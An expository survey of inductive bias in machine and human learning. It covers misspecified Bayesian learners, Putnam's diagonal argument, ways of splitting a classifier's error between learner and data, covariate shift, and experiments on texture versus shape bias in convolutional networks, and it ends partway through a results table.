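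In Utgoff's terms, which Turney uses, the gambler's bias is strong because she considers few hypotheses, and incorrect because the true one isn't among them. If she had given the true value of 55 per cent even a one-in-a-million chance at the start, it would have become as probable as the 45 per cent hypothesis after roughly 700 tosses, on average.

She also gets no warning comparable to an empty version space, because no sequence of heads and tails can rule out either of her hypotheses. After 1,000 tosses with 550 heads, she could calculate that a 45 per cent coin would produce at least that many heads less than once in a billion such trials, and begin to doubt her assumptions about the factory. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, because it only compares the hypotheses she already has.

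Berk also shows that belief may never settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. For example, a learner might judge a fair coin but consider only two possible chances of heads, 40 and 60 per cent. Her odds on 60 per cent are then 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference drifts arbitrarily far in both directions and keeps returning to zero, so she will alternate forever between near certainty of one hypothesis and near certainty of the other.

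### Bayesian regression with the wrong noise

The theorems about convergence to the closest hypothesis depend on conditions that fairly ordinary statistical models can violate. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested a learner that predicts a number *Y* from a list of input variables. It could choose among models that used none of the variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to 50 or 100. All the models assumed that the random noise in *Y* was equally large everywhere.

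*Y* was actually 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. In one version of the experiment, the noise variance was the same for every data point, as the learner assumed. In the other, each point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with all the inputs and *Y* exactly zero, and otherwise had twice the usual noise variance, so the average noise variance was the same in both versions. The learner could express the correct formula in both, and its only wrong assumption in the second was that the noise variance was constant.

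Standard Bayesian learning did very well in the first version and badly in the second, where it gave most of the posterior probability to models with far too many variables. Its predictions were poor, and less accurate than the posterior implied. This happened even though the easy points lay exactly on the correct line. It recovered at very large sample sizes, but needed more data with 100 variables available than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen think it might never recover with infinitely many variables. Their experiments suggest this but don't prove it. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar failure for a more artificial classification problem.

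The failure occurs because a Bayesian predicts with a weighted average of hypotheses. An average of many poor hypotheses can behave quite differently from any one of them, and here it gave the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis did. Roughly speaking, the complex formulas gave similar predictions at the easy points and different ones elsewhere, so their average resembled the uneven noise that no single model could represent. The learner therefore continued to favour the complex models even though they were worse at predicting *Y*.

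As a remedy, Grünwald and van Ommen raise each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' rule. With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and with η = 0 the learner never updates its beliefs. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each of a range of values, it goes through the observations in order and computes the average loss when a hypothesis drawn at random from the learner's current beliefs predicts the next observation. It then uses the value with the lowest total loss. Because SafeBayes scores each hypothesis separately, hypotheses that predict badly raise the loss even when their combined prediction is good. SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the assumption about noise was right and far better when it was wrong.

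The remedy works by making the learner trust correct evidence less. With η = 1/2, the player with the two-headed coin would need 20 heads instead of ten. This is worthwhile only if the hypothesis space contains a good hypothesis. The gambler would still settle on the 45 per cent coin, with odds after 20 tosses of about 800 to 1 instead of 635,000 to 1. The paper describes its experimental design as "evilly chosen" and leaves open how often real data cause the same trouble.

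### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable learner can enlarge its hypothesis space to cover every pattern that a computer could generate, which would be a natural response to misspecification. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to develop a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof.

The learner sees a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each new digit, gives a probability for what it will be. Suppose that a computer program can calculate these probabilities. Another program can then generate a computable sequence by running the learner at each step and choosing a digit to which the learner gives a probability of at most 1/2. The learner never gives the actual next digit a probability above 1/2, so it never converges on the pattern, even though it sees every digit correctly.

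The learner in the urn example who gave red a chance of 4/5 was using Laplace's rule. After *s* ones in *n* digits, this rule gives the next digit a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of being a 1. Suppose we always choose the digit that the rule makes less likely, and choose 1 when there is a tie. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we choose 1. It rises to 2/3, so we choose 0. It then returns to 1/2, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. Laplace's rule does not detect this obvious pattern because it ignores the order of the digits.

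We could add a hypothesis about alternating digits to this learner. But the improved learner would also be a program, and the same construction would produce another sequence on which it fails.

Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the argument shows only that a bad case exists. It is stronger in one way, because it doesn't average over random targets. The target is a single definite rule, and the learner never learns it despite endless feedback.

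One reply is that the learner need not be computable. There are only countably many computable hypotheses, so a learner could give each one positive weight. By the convergence theorem, it would eventually predict well whenever one of them was true. On any sequence, its total loss would also exceed that of any computable rival by at most a fixed amount. But Putnam's argument implies that no program can calculate this learner's predictions.

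Ray Solomonoff proposed a way around this in 1964, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. They widened the class of hypotheses to include some whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. This larger class does contain a universal member, which gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. However, making a prediction requires dividing one of these probabilities by another, and a program can't approximate the result from below. It can produce estimates that eventually approach the right answer, but it can't compute how close they are.

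Anyone using the method would have to stop at some point and act on the current estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable again and Putnam's argument applies to it. Supporters answer that the theory still provides an ideal for real learners to approximate. Sterkenburg objects that any computable method counts as an approximation if the універsal computer on which the theory relies is chosen suitably. He advises thinking about which biases a method should have instead of trying to approximate a method with none. That seems right for any learner that must answer in finite time.

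### Belot's charge of arrogance

A Bayesian's prior also determines how likely she thinks she is to find the truth. The convergence theorem gives a probability of 1 that the learner will succeed, but it assumes that one of her own hypotheses is true. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that such results count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. He also thinks many philosophers overestimate how much truth there is in the idea that Bayesians who spread their belief widely are certain to reach the truth.

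The gambler, for example, is certain before the first toss that she will eventually identify the right kind of coin, because she would on either of her hypotheses. A learner using Laplace's rule is likewise certain that it won't face an endless alternation of 1s and 0s, because it gives that sequence a probability of zero. Belot's argument shows that a Bayesian who follows her prior can't take seriously the possibility that the prior itself will keep her from the truth. It doesn't show that Bayesians make more mistakes than other people.

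Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that we should understand convergence in terms of a finite number of observations, however large. This removes much of the apparent arrogance. The learner who wonders when emeralds will change colour is certain that she will eventually find out, but after any number of years she still allows some chance of a later change. She can say how confident she expects to be after a century, and she need not expect to be certain by then.

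Bayesians can also give up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of separate possibilities is the sum of their individual probabilities. Without this rule, the learner could give "always green" a probability of 1/2 and "green until some later year" the other 1/2, while giving each particular year a probability of zero. Ruling out one year after another would then leave her odds unchanged. If emeralds are always green, she will never become confident of it, and she can admit this from the start. This makes her more modest than an ordinary Bayesian, but she can no longer count on learning something that the ordinary Bayesian would learn.

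Neither reply helps the gambler, because a finite number of tosses is enough to mislead her, and with only two hypotheses there is no infinite sum to give up. To be usefully modest, she would have to reserve some probability for coins she hasn't thought of, or be willing to revise her list of hypotheses.

### Learners that mishandle true information

The learners described so far apply their rules perfectly. *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision* (Papadamos and Gierasimczuk, 2023) models learners that receive only true information but process it in a biased way. Each learner has a set of possible worlds, ranked by plausibility, and believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. It receives a stream of true statements about the actual world, which eventually includes every one it could observe. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the actual world and no other.

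They consider three ways of revising beliefs. In conditioning, the learner deletes every world that conflicts with the new statement. In lexicographic revision, it keeps all the worlds but ranks those that agree with the statement above those that don't. In minimal revision, it moves only the most plausible of the agreeing worlds to the top. Earlier work had shown that conditioning and lexicographic revision, with a suitable initial ranking, can succeed wherever any method can, but that minimal revision fails in some of those cases.

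One model of confirmation bias gives each belief a degree of stubbornness, the number of times the learner must hear contrary information before it responds. This bias provably makes all three methods strictly weaker. Suppose a learner wants to know whether it is raining and whether a shop is open, and ignores anything it hasn't heard at least twice. If it hears each true statement exactly once, it never revises its beliefs, so it fails to learn the truth unless it already believed the truth. It would recover if every true statement kept being repeated.

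In their model of framing bias, the learner takes each statement to be more specific than it is. It might hear that there is a bird in the garden and conclude that there is a sparrow. If the bird is a robin, a learner that uses conditioning deletes the actual world and can't get it back. A learner that uses lexicographic revision only ranks that world lower, and they prove that it can recover if the misreadings stop after a finite time and it then receives the full stream of true statements.

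A learner with anchoring bias changes its ranking of worlds as little as possible and picks at random when several tie for first place. In one example, the first statement leaves two worlds tied. The biased learner has an even chance of picking the right one immediately, while an unbiased learner needs a later statement to separate them. But if the biased learner uses conditioning and picks the wrong world, it permanently discards the true one. Anchoring can therefore speed up learning, but it removes the guarantee that conditioning and lexicographic revision will succeed.

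The paper also reports simulations in series of 200 tests, each with about five possible worlds and twelve observable statements. Without bias, conditioning found the actual world in 94 to 98 per cent of tests, lexicographic revision in 97 to 99 per cent, and minimal revision in 77 to 82 per cent. Some failures were unavoidable because the random set-ups included worlds that no learner could tell apart. The biased methods generally did worse, except for minimal revision with anchoring.

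Anchored learners also did better than unbiased ones when resources were limited. In these tests, each learner started with a budget of at most 100. Each revision halved the remaining budget, and the learner had to stop when its budget fell below 1, which allowed at most seven revisions. Part of the anchored learners' advantage probably comes from how the tests define success. An unbiased learner fails if it still has two possibilities left when its budget runs out, whereas an anchored learner guesses and is sometimes right.

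Limited resources can also lead to lasting errors. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, describes learners with only a few mental states, who record which way each piece of evidence points but not how strongly. Such learners usually do better if they ignore weak evidence, since it mostly adds noise. But some questions have rare, strong evidence on one side and common, weak evidence on the other, so learners who ignore weak evidence count mostly the first side. Compte's example is some maternity nurses' belief that more babies arrive at full moon.

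Suppose one night in 20 is busy regardless of the moon, and a nurse wonders whether a full moon doubles that chance. A busy full-moon night is twice as likely if the moon has this effect as if it doesn't, while a quiet one is only 19/18 times as likely if it doesn't. Out of 20 full-moon nights, typically one is busy and 19 are quiet. A Bayesian who counts all of them multiplies the odds on a lunar effect by 2 × (18/19)¹⁹, or about 0.7, and so moves towards the truth. A nurse who ignores weak evidence counts one night in favour of the effect and none against. The longer she works there, the more evidence she seems to have for it, even though she remembers every busy night correctly.

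Trust in a source can have a similar effect. Asher and Hunter (2021), in *Interpretive Blindness*, describe a learner who relies on a single body of testimony and is 60 per cent confident in a hypothesis that supports it. Each new instalment is four times as likely if that hypothesis is right as if it is wrong, so three instalments raise the odds from 3:2 to 96:1. The learner also comes to distrust anything that this testimony doesn't mention. Asher and Hunter prove that, under these assumptions, the learner's belief in other sources falls towards zero, and so does the weight it gives to facts that only those sources report.

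They note that the source can achieve this just by repeating itself. Repetition helped the stubborn learner to accept the truth, but here it makes the learner more confident without giving it new information. A source is likely to repeat its claims whether or not they are true, so the likelihood ratio for a repeat should be close to 1 instead of 4. The learner applies Bayes' rule correctly but makes a false assumption about where its evidence comes from, much as the gambler did with her coin.

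## Separating the learner's share of an error from the data's share

The gambler and the nurse saw nothing false, so their errors must have come from the way they learned. In most real cases, nobody knows in advance that the evidence is correct. Someone whose classifier makes mistakes has to work out whether to change the learner, collect different examples or check the labels. A useful first step is to split the error into parts with different causes.

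### The parts of an error

Some errors are unavoidable for any learner. Suppose a doctor knows only a patient's temperature, and 70 per cent of patients with a temperature of 38.5°C have flu. Her best policy is to diagnose flu in everyone with that temperature, and she will be wrong for 30 per cent of them. The Bayes risk is the average of these lowest possible error rates over all the cases a classifier will meet. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) calls a rule that achieves it the Bayes optimal predictor.

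Let *R*(*h*) be the probability that a hypothesis *h* misclassifies a new case, and let *R*₀ be the Bayes risk. If *b* is the best hypothesis in the learner's space and *h* is the one it picks, then

*R*(*h*) = *R*₀ + [*R*(*b*) − *R*₀] + [*R*(*h*) − *R*(*b*)].

The first bracket is the approximation error, which remains even if the learner picks *b*, the best rule it can express. The second is the estimation error, the extra error from picking something other than *b*, usually because the learner had too few examples. For the learner that could describe the staircase light only with conjunctions, the Bayes risk was zero and the approximation error was 25 per cent.

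Estimation error depends on both the learner and the data, so dividing error into approximation error and estimation error does not separate the learner's share from the data's. Some learners need more examples than others. Arbel and colleagues compare two designs of neural network for classifying images. A convolutional network applies the same small filter to every part of a picture, a strong assumption that suits most images, and it does well on fairly small collections. A vision transformer makes fewer assumptions. It does better than convolutional networks on some tasks, such as classifying a collection of 300 million pictures, but it needs far more data to do so.

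Estimation error also includes mistakes caused by a preferential bias. The player who started at 1,000 to 1 against a two-headed coin had the truth in her hypothesis space, so she had no approximation error. Her mistake after nine heads was an estimation error, and a player with a weaker prior would not have made it on the same tosses.

Approximation error depends on the best hypothesis the learner can express, while statistical bias depends on the average of the hypotheses it picks. The trees in Dietterich and Kong's simulation had a statistical bias but practically no approximation error, because a tree with enough splits could follow the slanted line arbitrarily closely. The trees' systematic mistakes were therefore part of the estimation error.

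A learner can also have no statistical bias and still give a wrong answer every time. Suppose it can estimate a coin's chance of heads only as 45 or 95 per cent, when the true chance is 55 per cent. If it picks 95 per cent for one sample in five and 45 per cent for the rest, its estimates average exactly 55 per cent, so its statistical bias is zero.

### Where unrepresentative samples and wrong labels enter

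In this formula, any harm from data bias ends up in the estimation error, although more examples of the same kind would not reduce it. To separate the two, let *g* be the hypothesis that the learner would pick if it had unlimited data from the same source as its sample. Then

*R*(*h*) − *R*(*b*) = [*R*(*g*) − *R*(*b*)] + [*R*(*h*) − *R*(*g*)].

The first bracket is a mismatch error. Unrepresentative sampling and wrong labels can both contribute to it, because either can make *g* differ from *b*. The second bracket comes from the limited size of the sample. It can be negative, because a learner sometimes finds a better hypothesis by luck from a small sample than it would from a large one.

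The size of mismatch error depends on the learner, even though the error seems to belong to the data's share. Suppose items lie evenly on a scale from 0 to 1 and the positive ones lie between 0.4 and 0.9, as they might if a medicine worked only within a range of doses. Learner A can express any interval, while learner B can express only rules of the form "positive above a cut-off". Both have unlimited data with correct labels and pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on their sample. The table shows the share of real items that each learner gets wrong.

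| | Learner A (any interval) | Learner B (cut-off only) |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 0% | 10% |
| 60% of the sample from 0.9 to 1, the rest evenly from below | 0% | 50% |

On the representative sample, B puts its cut-off at 0.4 and is wrong only about the items above 0.9. On the skewed sample, that cut-off would misclassify 60 per cent of the examples, so B instead calls everything negative, which misclassifies only the 22 per cent that are positive. Half of the real items are positive, and B gets all of them wrong. A finds the interval from 0.4 to 0.9 in both samples because that interval fits every example.

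The formula divides B's 50 per cent error into 10 points of approximation error and 40 of mismatch error. But A had no mismatch error on the same skewed sample. Replacing B with A first removes all 50 points, leaving none for a better sample to correct. Correcting the sample first removes 40 points, and replacing B then removes the other 10. Averaging the two orders would attribute 30 points to the learner and 20 to the data, but this split would only be a convention. The 40 points arise from the limited hypothesis space and the skewed sample together, so removing either one eliminates them.

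The interaction can also be abrupt. In reality, 10 per cent of items lie above 0.9. B keeps its cut-off at 0.4 until these items make up more than 5/14 of the sample, or about 36 per cent, and then it classifies everything as negative. A sample with 30 per cent of its examples above 0.9 is unrepresentative, but even B makes no more errors after training on it than after training on a representative sample.

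If the sample omits the range from 0.9 to 1 altogether, B picks 0.4, fits every example and errs on 10 per cent of real items. Having no examples from the top of the range is therefore less harmful to B than having too many. A can end its interval anywhere from 0.9 to 1 without contradicting an example. If it prefers the shortest interval that fits, it makes no errors. If it prefers the longest, it errs on 10 per cent, the same as B. The sample doesn't favour the shortest interval over the longest, because it would have been the same if the positives had run all the way to 1, and the shortest interval would then have been wrong.

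### Covariate shift

Hidetoshi Shimodaira proved a general result about this interaction in *Improving Predictive Inference under Covariate Shift by Weighting the Log-Likelihood Function* (2000). Covariate shift occurs when the sample contains the wrong mix of instances but the relation between instances and labels stays the same, as in both unrepresentative samples above. The usual correction is to weight each example by its kind's share of the real cases divided by its kind's share of the sample. In the sample with 60 per cent of its examples from the top of the range, each of those examples would get a weight of 1/6 and each of the others 2.25.

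Shimodaira studied learners that use maximum likelihood, which means picking the hypothesis that gives the data the highest probability. When training and test inputs are distributed differently, such a learner can weight each training example by the probability density of its input in the test distribution divided by its density in the training distribution. If the learner's hypothesis space doesn't contain the truth, these weights are the best choice once the sample is large enough. If it does contain the truth, fitting without weights is best. For moderate samples, the best weights can lie between these weights and equal weights.

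A and B don't use maximum likelihood, but weighting affects them in much the same way. With the weights, B's cut-off of 0.4 has a weighted error of 10 per cent, and calling everything negative has a weighted error of 50 per cent, so B returns to 0.4. A picks the right interval with or without weights. In a limited sample, the weights would make A less accurate, because A would rely heavily on a minority of the examples. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 examples weighted in this way carry about as much information as 490 unweighted ones.

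### Testing where an error comes from

The quickest check is to compare a learner's error on its training examples with its error on examples held back from training. Hellström and colleagues note that a learner with too small a hypothesis space fits training data and new data equally badly. B does this on the representative sample, with an error of 10 per cent on both. If a learner makes few errors in training and many on new examples, the usual diagnosis is overfitting, which means it has learned patterns peculiar to its training set.

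This check works only if the held-back examples resemble the real cases. If they come from the same source as the skewed sample, B's error seems to be 22 per cent when it is really 50. If they come from the source that omits the top of the range, B appears to make no errors. To find out more, an investigator has to change one thing at a time and measure how the error on real cases changes.

She might start by adding representative data. If the error falls, the old sample was too small or too skewed for this learner. If it stops falling at some level above zero, as B's does at 10 per cent, the learner may be unable to express the truth, the features may not determine the label, or the new examples may have the same faulty labels as the old ones. More data alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

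A lack of improvement is also hard to interpret. Suppose B has the skewed sample and the investigator adds representative examples equal to half its size. Items above 0.9 still make up 43 per cent of the total, so B still classifies everything as negative and its error stays at 50 per cent. If she stopped there, she might wrongly conclude that the sample had not caused the error. Once she has added about 95 per cent as many examples as were in the original sample, the error suddenly drops to 10 per cent. With large neural networks, more data can even increase the error for a time, according to work that Arbel and colleagues review.

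The added data must also be representative in every respect that matters, and those respects may be unknown. Bridewell and colleagues imagine a data set with too few low-income households. Its owners add more of them from a single region because those data are convenient to get. The proportion of low-income households is now right, but what the learner finds out about these households may be true only of that region.

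Reweighting doesn't require new examples, but the investigator has to know how the mix of cases in the sample differs from the real mix. If the weights change what the learner picks, as they do for B, the skew in the sample affected the result. By Shimodaira's result, this also suggests that the learner is misspecified, since a learner that can express the truth should reach nearly the same answer with or without the weights if it has plenty of data. Reweighting can't correct wrong labels, and it can't fill in a range that the sample omits, because that range has no examples to weight.

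The most direct way to show that the learner contributed to an error is to keep the data the same and change only the learner. When A replaces B on the skewed sample, the error drops from 50 per cent to zero, so the sample did not make B's error unavoidable. But a successful replacement doesn't prove that the data were adequate, since even a learner that ignores its data can happen to be right. For example, A with a preference for short intervals succeeds by luck on the sample that omits the top of the range.

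A better question is whether the evidence was enough to distinguish the true hypothesis from its rivals. If the positives might end at 0.9 or at 1, and the sample would be the same in both cases, no learner can be right in both. The error then comes from underdetermination, and changing the learner can only move it from one case to the other. The investigator therefore needs a reason to trust the replacement learner other than its success on this problem.

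Correcting wrong labels affects learners differently. Suppose someone labels a representative sample but wrongly marks every item above 0.9 as positive. A learns the interval from 0.4 to 1 and errs on 10 per cent of real items. B keeps its cut-off at 0.4 and also errs on 10 per cent, but it now fits its training labels perfectly. Correcting the labels eliminates A's error. B's error stays the same, but its training error rises from zero to 10 per cent, which reveals a limitation that the wrong labels had hidden. The original labels may therefore have been wrong even if correcting them doesn't reduce the error.

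Random mistakes in the labels are less harmful than systematic ones. Flipping one label in ten at random moves every rule's apparent error closer to 50 per cent but doesn't change the order of the rules from best to worst. With unlimited data, A and B would therefore pick the same rules as before, though with few examples, correcting the labels could make a large difference.

All four tests assume that the learner is given its sample. Bridewell and colleagues point out an exception in active learning, where the algorithm helps choose its own examples. Suppose B requests labels only for items near its current guess. It requests the label for 0.5, which is positive, then for 0.25, which is negative, and continues until it closes in on 0.4. B never asks about items above 0.9, so its own choices leave the top of the range out of the sample. Adding representative data would expose the problem,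 even though the source of the data was not at fault.

### Assumptions that work like data

Even when a learner does not influence its sample, its share of an error can be hard to separate from the data's share. Laplace's rule, for example, gives the same estimate as adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed coin tosses and then taking the proportion of heads. A stronger prior of the same type is equivalent to adding more imaginary tosses.

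Suppose one learner has a prior equivalent to having seen 50 heads and 50 tails. Another uses Laplace's rule, but a careless assistant has recorded 49 heads and 49 tails that never occurred. With *s* heads in *n* real tosses, both learners estimate the chance of heads as (*s* + 50)/(*n* + 100). After eight heads in ten real tosses, both estimate 53 per cent, and they will continue to agree after any further tosses because the first learner's prior has the same effect as the second's false data. We can tell the two cases apart only by checking where the extra tosses came from. Deleting the assistant's entries improves only the second learner's estimates.

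Exclusive biases are harder to redescribe as data. Each setting of the staircase light is "on" under some conjunctions and "off" under others, so any imaginary label would rule out some of the conjunctions. No set of imaginary labels therefore leaves exactly the nine conjunctions. An outright restriction on the hypothesis space belongs more clearly to the learner than a preference does.

A measure from Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, puts assumptions and examples on one scale. It is the amount of information a learner still needs in order to generalize well:

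*I*(ε) = −log P(a random hypothesis has an error of at most ε).

The random hypothesis can be drawn from those that fit the training data. After two labels, the block learner had 64 of the 256 possible concepts left, one of which was right. If all 64 are equally likely, it needs 6 bits of inductive bias to make no errors. Each further correct label halves the number of concepts and reduces the bias needed by one bit, so an example can take the place of an assumption.

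Boopathy and colleagues stress that the figure depends on the hypothesis space we start from. If we consider only the six concepts that name a single feature, such as "blue" or "cube", the same two labels leave "blue" and "cube", and the learner needs only 1 bit to choose between them. The learner still relies on the other assumptions, but they are now built into the hypothesis space, so the figure doesn't count them. The same happens when everyone investigating an error takes a certain type of model for granted and blames the data for whatever goes wrong within it.

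Priors matter most where examples are scarce. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses AI systems whose operators have a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. One example is a system that decides whether to hire a person who belongs to a rare minority. If the training data contain little relevant information about such a person, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the prior determines the decision. With prior odds of 3 to 1 against hiring and a ratio of 1.2 in favour, the odds are still 2.5 to 1 against. Better data with a ratio of 12 would make them 4 to 1 in favour, but so would a more favourable prior with the old data. Either change could correct a wrong rejection, so correcting it by changing one factor doesn't show that the other didn't contribute to the error.

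Benthall and Shekman observe that people usually choose training data deliberately but often leave a system's inductive bias at its default settings. They suggest that the duty of care could lead to standard priors. A standard could specify the prior directly or specify a collection of similar tasks from which the system learns its prior. With the second method, the prior also comes from data, but from an earlier stage of learning.

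A threshold can combine with scarce data in a similar way. Hellström and colleagues describe a bank that approves a loan only if its system assigns the classification "approve" with enough confidence. The system's confidence is usually lower for groups with few past applicants, so the bank may turn down members of those groups even when the system classifies them correctly. More data on those groups or a different threshold would help.

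Data augmentation turns an assumption into training examples. A programmer makes extra examples by shifting, rotating or otherwise distorting the ones she has, and keeps the original labels. Arbel and colleagues call this "a sort of inductive bias", because she has to know which changes leave the label the same. If she turns a handwritten 6 upside down and keeps its label, she gives the learner a picture of a 9 labelled "6". Someone who inspected only the training set would find a labelling error, but its cause is her false assumption that the rotation preserves the label.

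A programmer can often build the same assumption into either the data or the learner. To teach a network that an object's position doesn't matter, she can add shifted copies of each picture to the training set or use a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. Changing the data can also make up for a bias in the learner. Convolutional networks tend to rely more on texture than on shape, and Arbel and colleagues mention training on the same shapes with different textures as a remedy. So when new data remove an error, the old data may still have been a representative sample that suited a different learner.

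The choice of features causes the most trouble for the error formula, because Bayes risk is the error that no classifier could avoid with the features recorded. In the eight-block example, cubes are stable and spheres are not. If the records include shape but the learner has no term for it, the Bayes risk is zero and the learner has an approximation error of 50 per cent. If nobody recorded shape, no rule based on size and colour can do better than 50 per cent, so the same mistakes on the same blocks count as Bayes risk.

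Hellström and colleagues call the choice of features and labels "specification bias" and place it in the generation of data, not in learning. That fits the case where nobody recorded shape, because changing the learner would not help without a new measurement. It fits less well where the records include shape but a designer leaves it out of the learner's input. Whether her decision belongs to the learner or to the data depends on whether we count feature selection as part of the learner, and an attribution should make that clear.

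### Comparing model, data and system

*The Gold in Bias* (Maghool and Ceravolo, 2026) classifies 30 types of bias in AI with three overlapping circles. M is what the model has learned, D is what the training and test data contain, and S is what the system in the real world requires. When a model learns a pattern from its data that doesn't hold in the real world, the pattern falls in M ∩ D ∩ ¬S, the overlap of M and D that lies outside S. When the data leave out part of the real world, the missing part falls in S ∩ ¬D ∩ ¬M, the part of S outside both D and M.

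The third circle is useful because ordinary testing compares the model only with the data. B agrees with every example in the sample that omits the top of the range, including any held back for testing. Its error shows up only when we compare it with the real items.

The scheme is less successful with inductive bias. Maghool and Ceravolo accept that such a bias need not be harmful, and they illustrate a harmful one with a hospital that uses logistic regression to predict which patients will return within 30 days. The model adds a separate contribution from each feature to the logarithm of the odds, so it can represent some effects that multiply. But certain chronic conditions raise the risk much more in combination than their separate contributions suggest, so the model underestimates the risk for patients who have several of them.

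They classify this bias as "systematic misclassification", the category for errors that persist where all three circles overlap (M ∩ D ∩ S). But the formula they give for it is S ∩ D ∩ ¬M, which contradicts that category by placing the error outside M. The formula describes something that is true of the world and present in the data but that the model has failed to learn. Elsewhere in the scheme, that region mainly represents features that fail to capture what matters.

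The trouble may come from an ambiguity about what the circles contain. If they contain individual cases, the hospital's patients are in all three, because they exist, appear in the records and each receive a prediction from the model. If the circles contain patterns, the combined effect of the conditions is in the world and in the data but not in the model. On the second reading, the formula describes an exclusive bias well. It applies equally to B, which never learns that items above 0.9 are negative, although the representative sample shows this plainly. But it doesn't distinguish a learner that can't express a pattern from one that can but ranks it too low.

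"Systematic misclassification" is also too broad to guide a repair. Maghool and Ceravolo write that incorrect labels and inadequate features make it worse, and they list labelling bias both here and under incorrect labels. The category also includes underrepresented classes, badly chosen thresholds and the pursuit of the wrong objective, which has a different formula, M ∩ D ∩ ¬S. These faults can all produce the same stable errors but call for different remedies. An engineer told only that her classifier had systematic misclassification would not know whether to change the learner or check the labels.

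They recommend addressing harmful inductive bias with more flexible models, such as neural networks, and fewer assumptions built in by hand. Replacing B with A follows this advice, and would probably help the hospital if it has enough records. With few records, a flexible model could do worse than the simple one, because estimation error might rise by more than approximation error falls. A simpler test would be to add one term for the combination of conditions to the existing model and refit it to the same records. If the model then stopped underestimating the risk for these patients, the original restriction was at least partly responsible.

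The hospital's records could still have made the problem worse. A model that can't represent the combined effect can't fit both patients with one condition and patients with several, so it fits the more numerous group better. If patients with several conditions are rarer in the records than on the wards, the model will underestimate their risk more than it would with a representative sample. Reweighting the records would reduce this error but would make the predictions for the other patients worse.

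## Controlled experiments with machines and people

An experimenter can control how the data are sampled and labeled, unlike someone who has only a hospital's records. Most experiments on inductive bias use one of two designs, each suited to a different question.

### Two designs

In the first design, different learners get the same correct examples, as learners A and B did with the skewed sample. Boopathy and colleagues also hold the training set fixed when they measure inductive bias. By their measure, neural networks have far more inductive bias than other flexible types of model, and some network designs have more than others.

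In the second design, the experimenter trains a learner on examples in which two cues agree, then tests it on cases where they conflict. The block learner had seen only a blue cube and a red sphere, so a blue sphere would match one example in colour and the other in shape.

This second design shows which cue the learner prefers when the evidence leaves the choice open. It can't show that the learner would keep that preference against contrary evidence, because the training examples contain none. To test that, the experimenter has to include training examples in which the cues conflict, make one cue more reliable than the other, and check that the learner can use the more reliable cue.

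### Texture and shape in photographs

Recent evidence indicates that a convolutional network with basic training depends heavily on small local details, and that better training greatly reduces this dependence. For several years, many researchers believed a broader claim, which Arbel and colleagues repeat, that convolutional networks recognize objects mainly by texture, whereas people go by shape.

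The older belief comes mainly from a conflict experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another, giving a cat, for example, the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these hybrids from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons.

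Many of the hybrids were hard to recognize. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. The networks did so between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time.

The networks' texture choices were not misclassifications. Elephants in ordinary photographs have both the shape and the skin of an elephant, so the training labels don't determine whether a cat with elephant skin should be called a cat or an elephant. The human participants were told in their instructions that there was no right or wrong answer.

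Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data but kept the same network design. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. It classified the hybrids by shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the network trained on the original photographs, so the network's design alone can't have fixed the preference.

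Another of their tests suggests why ordinary photographs encourage the use of local detail. They took a modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches nine pixels square, with no information about how the patches were arranged. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the right category was among its five best guesses 70.0 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for the full network. On the repainted pictures, the figures were 10.0 and 79.0 per cent. A network that tends to rely on local detail can do quite well on ordinary photographs, so training on them does little to correct that tendency.

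The network trained only on repainted pictures classified 60.2 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with its top prediction, compared with 76.1 per cent for the original network. A third network, trained on both kinds of picture and then on ordinary ones alone, reached 76.7 per cent.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identify three problems with the hybrid images. The "texture" often included colours and pieces of outline. It also covered the background, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. More generally, Burgert and colleagues argue that a learner may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues even though it could classify well without it.

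In their own method, they weaken one cue at a time in ordinary pictures and measure how much accuracy the learner keeps. They disrupt overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the parts of an object. A smoothing filter reduces texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removes colour. They tested 20 people and a dozen networks on 800 pictures, and this time people chose from written category names instead of icons. The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each learner kept.

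| Learner | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
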